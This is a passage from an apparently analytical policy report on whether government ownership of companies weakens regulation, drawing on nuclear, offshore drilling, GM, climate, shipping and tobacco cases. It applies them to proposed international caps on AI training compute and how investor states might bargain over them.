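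Carrigan also argues that combining duties is sometimes better, because agencies may need to coordinate closely. For example, supporters of the Federal Reserve's role in bank supervision say it gives the central bank information for setting interest rates. Commerce might benefit similarly if CAISI's tests helped its licensing office decide which models and chips were dangerous to export.

### Nuclear power and offshore drilling

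The Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote nuclear power and ensure that reactors were safe. Critics complained for years that its safety rules were too weak, and in 1974 Congress split the commission. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety, and another agency took over energy research and development.

The split did not immediately change how the regulators behaved. After the Three Mile Island reactor accident in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's work. The regulator then stopped issuing new operating licences for almost a year and tightened its requirements. Its independence may have made these changes easier, but it did not make them until the accident forced it to act.

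The Minerals Management Service (MMS) leased offshore drilling sites, collected money from oil companies and enforced safety rules. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil leaked into the Gulf of Mexico. A month after the spill began, the government decided to split MMS, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011). Interior Secretary Ken Salazar said the agency's missions conflicted.

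MMS had been lax. The Denver Post's *Tracking down Minerals Management Service's dysfunctional history of drilling oversight* (2010) reports that the agency accepted a BP spill plan that listed walruses among the Gulf's marine mammals. When a consultant warned that a device for stopping blowouts might fail in deep water, MMS required no changes.

Carrigan disputes the usual explanation that combining these duties made MMS lax. The agency's revenue staff worked mainly in Colorado, far from the officials who oversaw drilling in the Gulf. He puts more weight on political pressure. A Cato Institute review of his book says that Congress almost abolished MMS in the 1990s, and that the agency made its future more secure by expanding leasing and raising revenue. *Why Agencies Fail* similarly argues that MMS approved permits quickly because members of Congress from the Gulf region expected it to.

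This account suggests that the government's financial interest did contribute to the problem, but through Congress, which wanted the revenue, rather than through the agency's own accountants. Splitting MMS would not have changed what Congress wanted. Similarly, moving the Intel shares out of Commerce would not stop a president who wanted American AI to dominate from pressuring the licensing office.

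### General Motors

The US government tightened fuel economy rules while it owned part of General Motors (GM), a counterexample to the idea that governments avoid regulating companies they own. The Treasury owned about 61% of GM after the company's 2009 bankruptcy. In April 2010 the Obama administration issued rules requiring new cars and light trucks to average about 35 miles per gallon by 2016. In August 2012, when the Treasury still held almost a third of GM, the administration set a target of 54.5 miles per gallon for 2025.

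One likely reason is that different officials did the two jobs. The Treasury held the shares, while the Environmental Protection Agency and the Transportation Department wrote the rules. The Treasury had also promised to stay out of GM's daily management, vote only on major questions and sell its shares as soon as practical. President Obama wanted stricter fuel rules before the government owned GM, and he announced the 2016 target before the company went bankrupt.

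The rules also cost GM less than they might seem to. They applied to its competitors too and spared the industry a separate set of standards in California, so the major carmakers supported them. They also did not limit how many cars GM could sell. A comparable AI rule would require every developer to make its models safer but would still let them train larger ones. The case therefore shows that a government can regulate a company in which it holds a majority stake, but not that it would accept a limit on that company's growth.

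The government's record on GM's safety is less reassuring. In 2011 a Chevrolet Volt caught fire about three weeks after a government crash test. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, did not disclose the fire until November. Republicans in Congress accused it of protecting the government's investment. The agency denied this and said it had needed time to find the cause.

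The Treasury sold its last GM shares in December 2013. Two months later, GM began recalling cars with a deadlier defect, an ignition switch that could shut off the engine and disable the airbags. A compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. Some GM employees had known about the problem for about a decade.

The same safety regulator had declined to open a formal investigation in 2007, before the government owned any GM shares, and again in 2010, when the government was the majority owner. Government auditors later found that the regulator analysed safety data poorly. Poor analysis is a better explanation than favouritism because it accounts for both decisions, though ownership may have made officials less willing to look again in 2010.

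### Which safeguards would work for Intel?

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that includes the United States, publishes voluntary guidelines for state-owned companies. It recommends that governments separate ownership from regulation, put their holdings under one body or coordinate them centrally, and report regularly on the whole portfolio. Intel probably falls outside the OECD's definition of a state-owned company because the government does not control it, but the guidelines are still a reasonable standard for a government with stakes in 41 companies.

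The Commerce Department holds the government's Intel shares and regulates exports by Intel and its competitors, so it fails the test of keeping ownership and regulation in separate ministries. Transferring the shares to the Treasury would be the simplest fix, and the GM case suggests it could work. But Commerce would still both promote AI exports and license them, and the president would still have authority over both departments.

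Non-voting shares would stop the government from voting to interfere in management, but it would still lose money if the share price fell. The Intel deal is already close to this, because Commerce must vote with the board on most questions. That restriction does not stop the government from favouring Intel when it regulates.

The government could place its shares in an independent fund, run by professional managers under a published mandate, so that no minister had to defend each investment. Norway's central bank manages the country's oil fund in roughly this way. The government would still benefit from the returns, and if the fund held only AI companies, a limit on frontier AI would affect the government's finances just as much. Federal agencies hold the American stakes directly, so the Intel stake doesn't have this safeguard today.

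Publishing the government's holdings, its contacts with the companies and its regulatory decisions would let outsiders look for favouritism, but it would not remove the conflict of interest. The US government has no consolidated list of its stakes, and it normally keeps export licensing records confidential. The public learned how many chips the Commerce Department had approved for Chinese buyers only because the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used a legal power to release the figures.

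A deadline for selling the government's shares would limit how long a conflict could last, but it might also make the government more protective of the share price as the sale approached. The Treasury had no fixed deadline for selling its GM shares, but it sold the last of them despite losing more than $10 billion on the rescue. Commerce may now sell its Intel shares, but the deal sets no deadline.

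A government can also improve enforcement without selling its shares. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky also suggests giving public bodies stronger incentives to comply and more help in doing so. Incentives might help if a state-owned data centre ignored safety rules. For Intel, the more important safeguard is a regulator that does not answer to the official who manages the shares.

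### From domestic rules to a treaty

All of this evidence concerns domestic regulation. None of it tests whether owning shares makes a government less willing to negotiate a limit with other countries. A president could keep ownership and regulation in separate departments and still reject a compute cap because he feared China.

The evidence is more useful for judging whether a government would enforce a cap after agreeing to one. The Commerce Department would be an obvious choice to enforce an American cap because it already tests models and controls chip exports. But Chinese negotiators might doubt that it would punish companies it also promotes, and Americans might have the same doubt about Chinese officials who police state telecom companies. A separate regulator in each country would help, but foreign inspectors would probably do more to reassure the other side.

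## Did owning oil companies make governments obstruct climate treaties?

Climate talks are a more direct test than domestic regulation, because some of the governments negotiating a limit own the companies it would hurt. Saudi Arabia controls Aramco, the world's largest oil company, and has resisted international action against fossil fuels since the early 1990s. But it also depends on oil for much of its income, and would whoever owned the wells. To separate the effect of ownership from that of dependence on oil income, we need countries that have only one of them.

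### How Saudi Arabia slows the talks

Saudi delegations have used both kinds of obstruction described in *Obstruction in the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (De Pryck, Viola and colleagues, 2025). Procedural obstruction slows or derails the negotiations. Substantial obstruction keeps an issue off the agenda or changes how the text defines it.

Countries signed the UN climate convention in 1992 and hold a summit, called a Conference of the Parties (COP), nearly every year. They have never agreed on a voting rule, partly because Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters opposed majority voting in the 1990s, so decisions need consensus, meaning that no country formally objects. In theory nearly 200 parties have a veto, but De Pryck and colleagues note that some can use it much more easily than others. A poor country with a small delegation may be unable to attend all the meetings.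 ADHRB's *Saudi Arabia’s Role in Obstructing the Energy Transition at COP30* (2026), from a human rights group critical of Gulf governments, describes how a Saudi-led coalition used the rule in 2025 to replace language on fossil fuels with general, non-binding wording. A government that is certain to object can also influence a text before anyone drafts it, because the chair has little reason to propose something that will fail.

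A summit is scheduled to last two weeks, so a delegation can prevent a decision by using up the time. World Energy Data's *Saudi Arabia is a wrecking ball in global climate talks* reports that Saudi delegates at COP28 in Dubai gave speeches that filled nearly all the time allotted to some meetings, and inserted wording that other countries were bound to reject into drafts. Joanna Depledge, a Cambridge researcher who has studied Saudi climate diplomacy for many years, says in the same article that American negotiators usually argue their objections well, whereas the Saudis often give "a flat 'no'" or raise points of procedure. Under the convention's draft rules, an unfinished item moves automatically to the next session's agenda, so running out of time doesn't end a proposal but can delay a decision by another year.

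Saudi Arabia has long asked other countries to compensate oil exporters for the income they would lose if the world burned less oil. Negotiators discuss this under the heading "response measures". The demand makes a treaty more expensive for rich countries. Oil exporters have also insisted that these talks advance at the same pace as talks on helping poor countries adapt to climate change. A small island state that wants money for sea walls may have to wait until the exporters are satisfied.

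**Scientific summaries.** The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews climate research for governments, which approve its summaries line by line. Diplomats rely on these summaries in treaty talks, so weakening their wording can later weaken the case for a limit. CSSN's *Decades of Systematic Obstructionism* (2023) calls undermining science a core Saudi strategy. Juhasz's *Suicidal Tendencies* cites an estimate by Alden Meyer of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, that Saudi Arabia made about 40% of the objections at one round of talks in Copenhagen. Most of these objections aimed to make the wording less certain or less urgent.

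Saudi Arabia also promotes carbon capture, which traps carbon dioxide from power stations and factories or removes it from the air. If a treaty lets countries comply by capturing emissions rather than burning less fuel, oil exporters can go on selling it.

Much of this evidence comes from Saudi Arabia's critics, and a government may oppose a treaty because it considers the terms unfair. The unexplained refusals are better evidence of obstruction than the demand for compensation, which other countries could negotiate over.

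### The failure in Antalya

The latest climate summit, COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, ended on 22 November 2026 without its main political declaration. NDTV's *Oil States Hijacked COP31* reports that, according to delegates and observers, Saudi Arabia would not move from its position that the text must not mention fossil fuels and should promote carbon capture. About 130 countries backed a letter insisting that any deal refer to the transition away from fossil fuels. Russia also ruled out any mention of fossil fuels, according to Business Standard's *Failure of COP31 talks exposes hard limits of climate cooperation* (2026). Saudi Arabia, Kenya and others objected to a deadline that would have ensured three scientific reports were available before countries review their progress in 2028.

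Others blame the EU. Chatterjee and Kung (2026) argue in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* that the EU's threat to walk out pushed developing countries too far. Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* cites sources in the Turkish presidency who said that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels based on earlier decisions, and that the EU then objected to provisions on trade. If so, Saudi Arabia was less rigid at the end than the negotiators quoted by NDTV suggest. But the presidency had reason to spread the blame, since several delegations accused it of giving Saudi officials better access.

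### The shipping vote

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, can decide by vote, so its talks on a carbon price show how governments oppose a limit when none of them has a veto. The IMO's "net-zero framework" would set limits from 2028 on emissions per unit of energy in a ship's fuel, and charge ships that exceeded them. In April 2025, 63 countries voted for the draft and 16 oil-producing states voted against it, according to India Shipping News' *US fails to block world's first global carbon price, but adoption delayed*.

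Governments met in London in October 2025 to adopt the framework, which required a two-thirds majority, but voted 57 to 49 to adjourn for a year. Kuehne+Nagel's *IMO to delay Net-Zero Framework vote for one year* reports that another 21 countries abstained, including Greece and Cyprus, and eight did not attend. Russia, China and the big oil exporters voted for the delay.

Accounts differ on who moved the adjournment. Argus Media's *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025) names Saudi Arabia, while Offshore Energy reports that Singapore proposed it and Saudi Arabia called the vote. Offshore Energy's account is more detailed and would explain why Argus named Saudi Arabia.

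The motion to adjourn suited opponents because it needed only a simple majority of the votes cast and spared governments from openly rejecting the carbon price. Saudi Arabia argued that countries were too divided to continue. Brazil replied that adjourning amounted to saying no, since all the dates in the framework would need reviewing, Lloyd's List reports. A narrow victory for supporters might not have lasted anyway, because states with more than half of the world's registered tonnage can overturn a vote by objecting in writing, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework*.

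The strongest pressure came from the United States, which has no national oil company. President Trump called the plan a "Global Green New Scam Tax on Shipping" and threatened sanctions against countries that voted for it, according to The Straits Times' *Moment of truth for maritime industry at London meet*. Gulf delegations and Russia accepted the principle of cutting shipping emissions but objected to the economic cost.

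Between April and October, votes on the opponents' side rose from 16 to 57. The two counts aren't quite comparable, because the October vote was to delay the framework, which is a milder position than rejecting it. But ownership of oil companies barely changed in those six months, and China moved from supporting the framework to supporting its postponement, so American threats explain the shift much better than ownership does.

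The talks resumed in November 2026 in a working group chaired by Sveinung Oftedal, a Norwegian. The group's meeting ended without an agreed text. According to a University College London summary reported in Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026), most of the states that spoke still backed the original design, while a minority, mainly oil producers, wanted weaker targets.

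The full committee then approved an outline for further negotiation that moved towards the minority's position. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) explains that the original framework had two levels of emissions targets, with different charges for missing each. The outline starts with a single level, which would later split in two, and leaves both the date and the numbers open. It also includes a proposal from Saudi Arabia, Iraq and other countries that would let a shipping company that missed its target invest in cleaner shipping and keep the returns, instead of paying into a fund for poorer countries.

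Washington still rejects any global levy. The Straits Times' *UN shipping agency talks end without carbon price deal* reports that Washington has proposed a voluntary scheme to reward ships for using alternative fuels, including liquefied natural gas. Governments will meet again in April 2027. They could adopt a weaker measure that October, and a carbon price could not begin before 2029.

### Ownership or dependence?

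In 2021, the political scientists Jeff Colgan, Jessica Green and Thomas Hale offered a general explanation of such conflicts, treating climate politics as a fight between the owners of two kinds of assets. Oil fields and coal plants lose value if governments act against climate change, while coastal property and farmland lose value if they don't. Compromise gets harder as more of each side's wealth comes under threat, because each is fighting for its economic survival. The recent talks fit this description. A delegate from an Asian country told Reuters that Saudi Arabia presented its demands at COP31 as almost existential. Tuvalu, a low-lying Pacific state, also called the threat it faces existential when it said it was ready to take the shipping dispute to international courts, according to Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships*.

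This theory predicts that a government with a great deal of oil wealth will resist limits, whether or not it holds that wealth as shares. Norway's tax system shows why shares can add little to what a government earns from oil. The Norwegian state owns 67% of Equinor, the country's largest oil company, and taxes oil profits at 78% whoever earns them. If Equinor makes a $50 profit on a barrel, the state collects $39 in tax, and its shares entitle it to 67% of the remaining $11, or about $7.40. If the state sold all its shares, it would still receive 84% of its previous income from that barrel. This calculation leaves out the state's direct stakes in oil fields, but most of its interest in Equinor's profits comes from taxation.

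In 2017, Saudi Arabia cut Aramco's income tax rate from 85% to 50% before selling some of the company's shares to investors. As the owner, the government could collect most of the lost tax as dividends. In the rule set out earlier, the value of its stake (sV) rose and its tax revenue (tY) fell, but the government's conduct in climate talks did not visibly change.

Research on national oil companies has found mostly domestic effects of state ownership. Cheon, Lackner and Urpelainen found in 2015 that governments with national oil companies were more likely to hold down petrol prices when oil became expensive. In a 2021 report for the Natural Resource Governance Institute, Manley and Heller estimated that national oil companies might invest more than $400 billion in projects that would break even only if the world missed its climate goals. Such investments could give a government another reason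 to resist a treaty. But neither study tests how governments negotiate, and no published study appears to isolate the effect of state ownership on a country's position in climate talks. De Pryck and colleagues attribute obstruction to past emissions, dependence on fossil fuels, political ideas and domestic vested interests, and do not list state ownership separately.

Changes in ownership offer only rough, mixed evidence. Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty with binding emissions targets, in December 2002, when the government still owned nearly a fifth of the oil company Petro-Canada. It sold those shares in 2004 and left the protocol in 2011. Russia ratified the protocol in November 2004, a month before the state company Rosneft took over the main production business of its private rival Yukos. With more of its oil industry state-owned, Russia then declined to accept targets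 for the protocol's second period. Russia fits the idea that ownership makes governments obstructive, but Canada contradicts it. Both countries also had other reasons for their decisions. Canada had elected a government hostile to the treaty and was going to miss its target. Japan, which produces hardly any oil, stayed out of the second period like Russia.

Saudi Arabia's own record is more useful because it controlled Aramco throughout. At COP28 in 2023, under a summit president who also headed the Emirati national oil company, it accepted a text that called for a transition away from fossil fuels. At the 2026 talks in Antalya, by most accounts, it resisted any mention of them. Its stake in Aramco was constant, so it cannot explain that change. Greater dependence on oil might explain it. CNA's *Saudi Arabia accused of playing spoiler after COP failure* (2026) reports that the economic pressure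 of the war and a forecast 3.3% fall in GDP had reinforced the country's reliance on oil. The weak American presence in Antalya might also explain it, since several negotiators thought this had strengthened Saudi Arabia's negotiating position.

### Norway and the United States

Norway shows that a government can own most of an oil company and still support climate treaties. It has taxed carbon emissions from its offshore oil industry since 1991 and ratified the Kyoto Protocol and the 2015 Paris Agreement. Because Norway has a sovereign wealth fund, its government's spending each year does not depend on that year's oil income, so a fall in oil sales would not force immediate spending cuts.

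The agreements require less of Norway than they may seem to, because each country counts the emissions from fuel burned on its own territory. The oil and gas that Norway exports add only their production emissions to its total, so it can meet its target while it continues to explore and export. Campaigners have noticed this contradiction, and the Climate Action Network, a coalition of environmental groups, gave Norway one of its mocking "Fossil of the Day" awards at five of the eight summits between 2015 and 2023. A treaty that capped oil production would be a harder test of Norwegian policy, but Norway has never had to vote on one.

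The United States is the opposite case. Private companies produce its oil, yet it never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, and President Trump withdrew it from the Paris Agreement. De Pryck and colleagues attribute this partly to conflicts between the president and Congress, presidents who denied climate change, and lobbying by the fossil fuel industry. At other times the United States has helped to broker agreements, including with China. Its position has changed with elections while its oil industry has stayed private, so state ownership can't have caused its obstruction, and governments can obstruct climate treaties without owning oil companies.

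The cases of Norway and the United States together suggest that ownership had only a minor influence on whether governments obstructed climate treaties. It may have mattered more in countries like Saudi Arabia, where ownership, dependence on oil and the ruling family's power are so closely connected that no comparison can separate their effects.

### State cigarette makers and the tobacco treaty

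Tobacco is a useful comparison because a state can own cigarette makers without depending on them as heavily as Saudi Arabia depends on oil. China's tobacco monopoly paid the government about 1.6 trillion yuan in taxes and profits in 2024, roughly 7% of government revenue. Japan's finance ministry owns about a third of Japan Tobacco, as the law requires.

Both governments joined the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, Japan in 2004 and China in 2005, but they tried to limit its requirements. During the negotiations, Japan pressed for flexible wording that let each country decide which measures were appropriate. At a meeting in Durban in 2008, Chinese delegates resisted putting pictures of diseased organs on cigarette packets, arguing that the packets showed famous Chinese landscapes. Employees of China's tobacco monopoly have regularly sat in the country's delegations.

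The 2016 article by Hogg, Hill and Collin considers whether state ownership is a "fundamental conflict of interest" or a "tremendous opportunity" for tobacco control. Thailand's strict controls, described earlier, support the second view. The United States, where all the large cigarette makers are privately owned, signed the treaty in 2004 but has never ratified it. Ownership therefore doesn't predict which governments join. It seems to matter more for how a government words its obligations and carries them out, especially when the owner and the regulator are the same body, as in China.

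Article 5.3 of the tobacco treaty requires governments to protect health policy from the industry's interests. Under guidelines the treaty's members adopted in 2008, governments should treat a state-owned tobacco company like any other. An AI treaty could include a similar rule, such as one barring officials who manage a government's AI shares from its delegation. China's record suggests that such a rule would need a means of enforcement.

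### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

| | Oil in Saudi Arabia | Cigarettes in China | Compute in investor states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of government revenue | About 60% in 2024 | About 7% in 2024 | Small so far |
| How long the assets last | More than 70 years of reserves at present output | As long as people keep smoking | About five years for chips, decades for power plants |
| Who can block a limit | Any party to the UN convention | Each country, within its own borders | Mainly the United States and China |
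| Who suffers the harm | Mostly other countries | Mostly its own citizens | Possibly everyone, including the owner |

The comparison between oil and AI is weakest on revenue. No government is known to get anything close to the share of its budget from AI that Saudi Arabia gets from oil. The UAE's stakes in AI companies are large for its economy, but it holds them as savings and doesn't use them to pay its civil servants. If dependence on oil revenue explains most of Saudi Arabia's conduct on climate treaties, today's AI investments give governments much less reason to obstruct limits on AI. That could change if a state replaced its oil income with income from data centres.

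Chips also lose value much faster than oil reserves. If a data centre's chips cost $20 billion and lose value evenly over five years, they will be worth $8 billion after three. A cap agreed now and starting in three years would put less than half of the original investment at risk. With the same notice, Saudi Arabia could sell only about 4% of its reserves. Long notice should make limits easier to accept for a government that owns hardware. It helps less with shares in an AI developer, such as MGX's shares in Anthropic, because their value, like an oil field's, depends on profits many years ahead.

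Saudi Arabia's tactics would threaten limits on AI less than they threatened climate treaties, at least in talks between the United States and China alone, because the Gulf states could not stop those two from agreeing to a training cap. But if either refused, other countries could do little, and the shipping vote suggests that a hostile United States could also discourage smaller countries from supporting a limit among themselves. In a large body that works by consensus, a single country could again block an agreement.

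The oil and tobacco cases give limited support to the idea that owners are more careful when they would suffer from the harm themselves. CSSN notes that Saudi Arabia has shown little sign of changing its strategy despite rising temperatures and falling groundwater at home. China's government pays part of the cost of treating its smokers and still sells them cigarettes. In both cases the harm is slow and the income arrives every year. A severe AI accident could be sudden and could destroy the owner's other wealth, which would give a government that believed the warnings a stronger reason for restraint. But there is much less agreement about the risks of advanced AI than about those of smoking or carbon dioxide, so a reluctant government could more easily dispute the AI risks.

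A government could use some of the same tactics against an AI treaty, even if it owned no AI company. If the treaty relied on a scientific panel whose summaries governments approved line by line, a state that opposed a cap could weaken the summaries before negotiations started. It could also propose safeguards on finished models instead of limits on training, much as Saudi Arabia proposes carbon capture instead of burning less oil.

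## Do investor states bargain differently over compute caps?

A cap on AI compute could start without the unanimous agreement that lets Saudi Arabia hold up climate summits, but the United States and China would have to take part. Both governments own part of the industry it would restrict. No negotiation over such a cap has begun, so the available evidence comes from draft treaties, from what each country would lose under different caps, and from how governments have acted on weaker measures.

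### What the MIRI draft would require

The draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025 sorts training runs into three levels, with the cap described earlier, 10²⁴ FLOP for one run, as the upper threshold. Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train freely. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must hand over its code and data in advance, use only methods on an approved list, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft bans training. Developers may keep using larger models they have already trained, but may not add more than 10²³ FLOP of training to them.

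A technical body could exempt safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. Every other medium-sized training run in the world, including any at a data centre in Abu Dhabi, would need the consent of both Washington and Beijing. The UAE would have no equivalent power over American or Chinese sites.

The rules for chips would work as follows:

1. Within 120 days, each country finds every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, moves it to a declared site and gives the technical body a list.
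2. It updates the list at least every 90 days and gives 14 days' notice before moving any chips.
3. Inspectors follow new chips from the factory to a declared site. A factory they cannot monitor has to stop making AI chips.
4. Sales of chipmaking equipment need the agreement of both the United States and China.

Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips because a group that small would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Such groups would be hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect a site with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, more than 600 times the size of a 16-chip group. They also note that Epoch AI could trace only 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. The draft therefore also relies on sales records, interviews and whistleblowers.

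Other international proposals rely more on devices inside chips that would measure or restrict how the chips are used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that these devices are not yet good enough to enforce a treaty. MIRI's researchers think making them secure could take two to five years, so they want human inspectors and fewer sites in the meantime.

The United States and China would be the first members of the governing council, and either could veto its decisions. The aim is for every country to join, and those that stayed out could not buy AI chips. Penalties would start with sanctions. According to MIRI's *Summary*, members could, as a last resort, carry out narrow cyber or military operations against a site developing superintelligence.

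Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would give up the American lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Companies would keep their chips, but if the US government had to seize chips to move them, the Constitution would require it to compensate the owners. The government could therefore end up paying for part of the agreement even if it owned no shares.

### Proposals that begin with other countries

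Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes including every country with advanced chip factories in the first negotiations, alongside the United States and China. That would include South Korea, and Taiwan if Beijing allowed it. A new agency would set compute limits with the members' agreement and could lower the limits as algorithms improved.

Barnett, also at MIRI, made a more modest proposal in August 2026. Governments would take steps to make a later halt possible, such as tracking the location of new chips and requiring companies to report what their models can do, but would not halt anything yet. He also suggested selling fewer chips to small buyers and renting them computing time instead. An investor state might welcome this because it would bring more customers to large data centres.

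Middle powers could also act without either superpower. One proposed agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. The EU and India together would roughly meet both conditions. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and imports of AI services, then move on to sanctions and embargoes if others continued dangerous research. Critics object that the United States could pressure members one at a time, as it did before the shipping vote in London.

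Forethought has published nearly the opposite advice, that middle powers should help the United States beat China in the AI race and use America's need for them as leverage. A country that followed this advice would have a reason to oppose a cap even if it owned no AI shares, because its influence would depend on the race continuing.

### Who pays under each formula?

The drafts above mainly limit training. A treaty could instead limit how much compute each country holds, and how the costs are divided would then depend on the formula for setting each country's limit.

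Suppose the United States has 75 of the world's 100 units of compute, China has 15 and all other countries together have 10. This is close to the split Pilz and colleagues found among AI supercomputers in 2025. A treaty could reduce the total to 45 units either by capping each of the three at 20 units or by cutting each by 55 percent.

| | Units before | Lost under a ceiling of 20 | Lost under a proportional cut |
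|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 75 | 55 | 41.25 |
| China | 15 | 0 | 8.25 |
| All others | 10 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Total | 100 | 55 | 55 |

The United States keeps 13.75 more units under the proportional cut than under the ceiling, and China and the other countries together keep 13.75 fewer. The two treaties also differ over time, because under the ceiling China could add 5 units and the other countries 10, bringing the total back up to 60.

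Suppose each unit is 200,000 chips at $30,000 each, or $6 billion. The choice of formula is then worth $82.5 billion to the United States and $49.5 billion to China. If the US government owned 10% of American compute, its part of the $82.5 billion would be $8.25 billion. That stake would make it push slightly harder for the proportional cut, which it would prefer anyway.

Holdings abroad could make a bigger difference, because they can change which side a government takes. Imagine a small state with *h* units at home and, through shares, *f* units in the United States. Under the ceiling it loses nothing at home but 55/75, or about 73%, of its American holding. Under the proportional cut it loses 55% of both. It therefore does better under the proportional cut when

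0.733*f* > 0.55(*h* + *f*)

which is true when *f* is more than three times *h*. With 1 unit at home and 4 in the United States, it would lose 2.93 units under the ceiling and 2.75 under the proportional cut.

A state like this would side with Washington on the formula, although a non-investor state with the same computers at home would side with Beijing. Norway may be an example, since its oil fund owns shares in the companies that hold most of the world's compute. The UAE could move toward Beijing's position as it installs more computers at its Abu Dhabi campus. The calculation assumes a unit of compute is equally valuable everywhere and ignores security, which could easily matter more.

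### Building early, hiding chips and asking for exemptions

A proportional cut needs a baseline date on which inspectors count each country's compute. If governments know the date in advance, they have a reason to build more before it. Suppose China doubles its compute to 30 units before the count, and the treaty still allows 45 units in total. China's allowance rises from 6.75 to 11.7 units, and the other countries' allowances shrink.

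If the United States doubles its compute too, most of the advantage disappears. The United States ends up with 35.5 units instead of 33.75 and China with 7.1 instead of 6.75, after they build another 90 units between them. The other countries' allowance falls from 4.5 to 2.4. Negotiators could avoid this race by choosing a baseline date that has already passed, as the Kyoto Protocol did when it measured most countries' emissions cuts against 1990.

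Under a compute cap, a government has more reason to hide chips than to build more that inspectors would count. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile compute to keep using it without monitoring. A state-owned data centre would make this easier, because fewer private investors and lenders would know what was in it.

Governments would also ask for exemptions. Barnett thinks they may refuse to let inspectors into military data centres, and a government that owns data centres could try to classify more of them as military. If the United States exempted 15 units, it could hold 35 under a ceiling of 20. China would presumably want the same exemption. The MIRI draft allows exemptions for safe activities but gives both countries a veto over them, so each could approve the other's exemptions in return for its own, while smaller states would need approval from both.

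### Why a long agreement is hard to negotiate

The political scientist James Fearon examined this kind of bargaining in his 1998 article *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, which divides cooperation into two problems. Governments first have to agree on one of several possible deals, then make sure that everyone keeps it. If they expect to deal with each other for a long time, enforcement gets easier, because a government that cheats may lose many years of cooperation. But reaching agreement gets harder, because each government will have to live with the terms for longer and so has more reason to hold out for better ones.

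Suppose the better formula is worth $10 billion a year to a government, and each year without a deal costs it $20 billion. If the deal will last two years, the better formula is worth $20 billion in total, so holding out for more than a year makes no sense. If the deal will last 20 years, the formula is worth $200 billion, and the government could hold out for up to ten years. MIRI's researchers want a halt that could last for decades, which makes a long dispute over the terms more likely.

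A financial stake can lower the cost of waiting. If the government in this example also gained $15 billion a year on its AI shares while talks continued, each year of delay would cost it only $5 billion, and it could hold out four times as long. A stake might therefore lengthen negotiations without leading a government to reject a limit openly. This effect depends on rising share prices, and Intel's fell sharply in the second half of 2026.

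Fearon's argument may also explain why governments sign declarations so readily. They have little reason to bargain hard over terms they don't expect anyone to enforce. A quick agreement on an incident hotline is therefore a poor guide to how the same governments would behave if a treaty required them to switch off data centres.

His reasoning about enforcement applies less well to AI. The threat of losing future cooperation deters a government only if it expects to need that cooperation. If one secret training run could produce a decisive military advantage, a government might give up the treaty to get it. The MIRI draft therefore relies heavily on inspections and the ability to shut sites down.

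### What other countries can offer or withhold

A few countries outside the United States and China control supplies that both need. Koopmanschap and Barten note that ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of those chips. Three companies make the fast memory that AI processors use, and two of them are South Korean.

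Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could stop most new data centre construction by restricting exports, but existing data centres would keep running. Taiwan and South Korea may also be reluctant to do this because their public investments could lose value. Taiwan's government owns about 6% of TSMC, and South Korea's national pension fund owns parts of both Korean memory makers. The Netherlands has no comparable state holding in ASML, but it already restricts what ASML sells to China, partly because of American pressure, so it might find it hard to use the same power against the United States.

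The EU can use the AI Act to keep a model off its market, which would cost American developers revenue but would not stop them from training the next one. Smaller countries mainly have their votes and signatures, which can make a cap look like a common rule instead of a private arrangement between two powers but would not force either power to accept it.

### The American position since 2024

The US government became less willing to accept international rules on AI after President Trump took office in January 2025, seven months before it took a stake in Intel. Under President Biden, the United States had sponsored the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed without a vote in March 2024. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make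 Decisions on Nukes*.

| Date | American position | Government's AI holdings at the time |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Agrees with China on human control of nuclear weapons | No Intel shares |
| February 2025 | Refuses to sign the Paris summit statement | No Intel shares |
| February 2026 | Votes against a UN scientific panel on AI | Intel stake |
| September 2026 | Agrees to talks and an incident channel with China, but rejects a slowdown | Intel stake |
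| November 2026 | Agrees with China on human control of major military actions | Intel stake, worth about $28 billion |

The Paris statement required very little of its signatories. About 60 countries and organisations, including China, France, India and Japan, supported general aims such as open, ethical and trustworthy AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Britain said the text was too vague about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

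A year later, the UN General Assembly voted on the members of a 40-person panel to study AI's effects and risks. The American representative called the panel an overreach and said the United States would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" (AP, 2026). She also said her country wanted to accelerate innovation and build up its infrastructure, neither of which the panel had the power to restrict.

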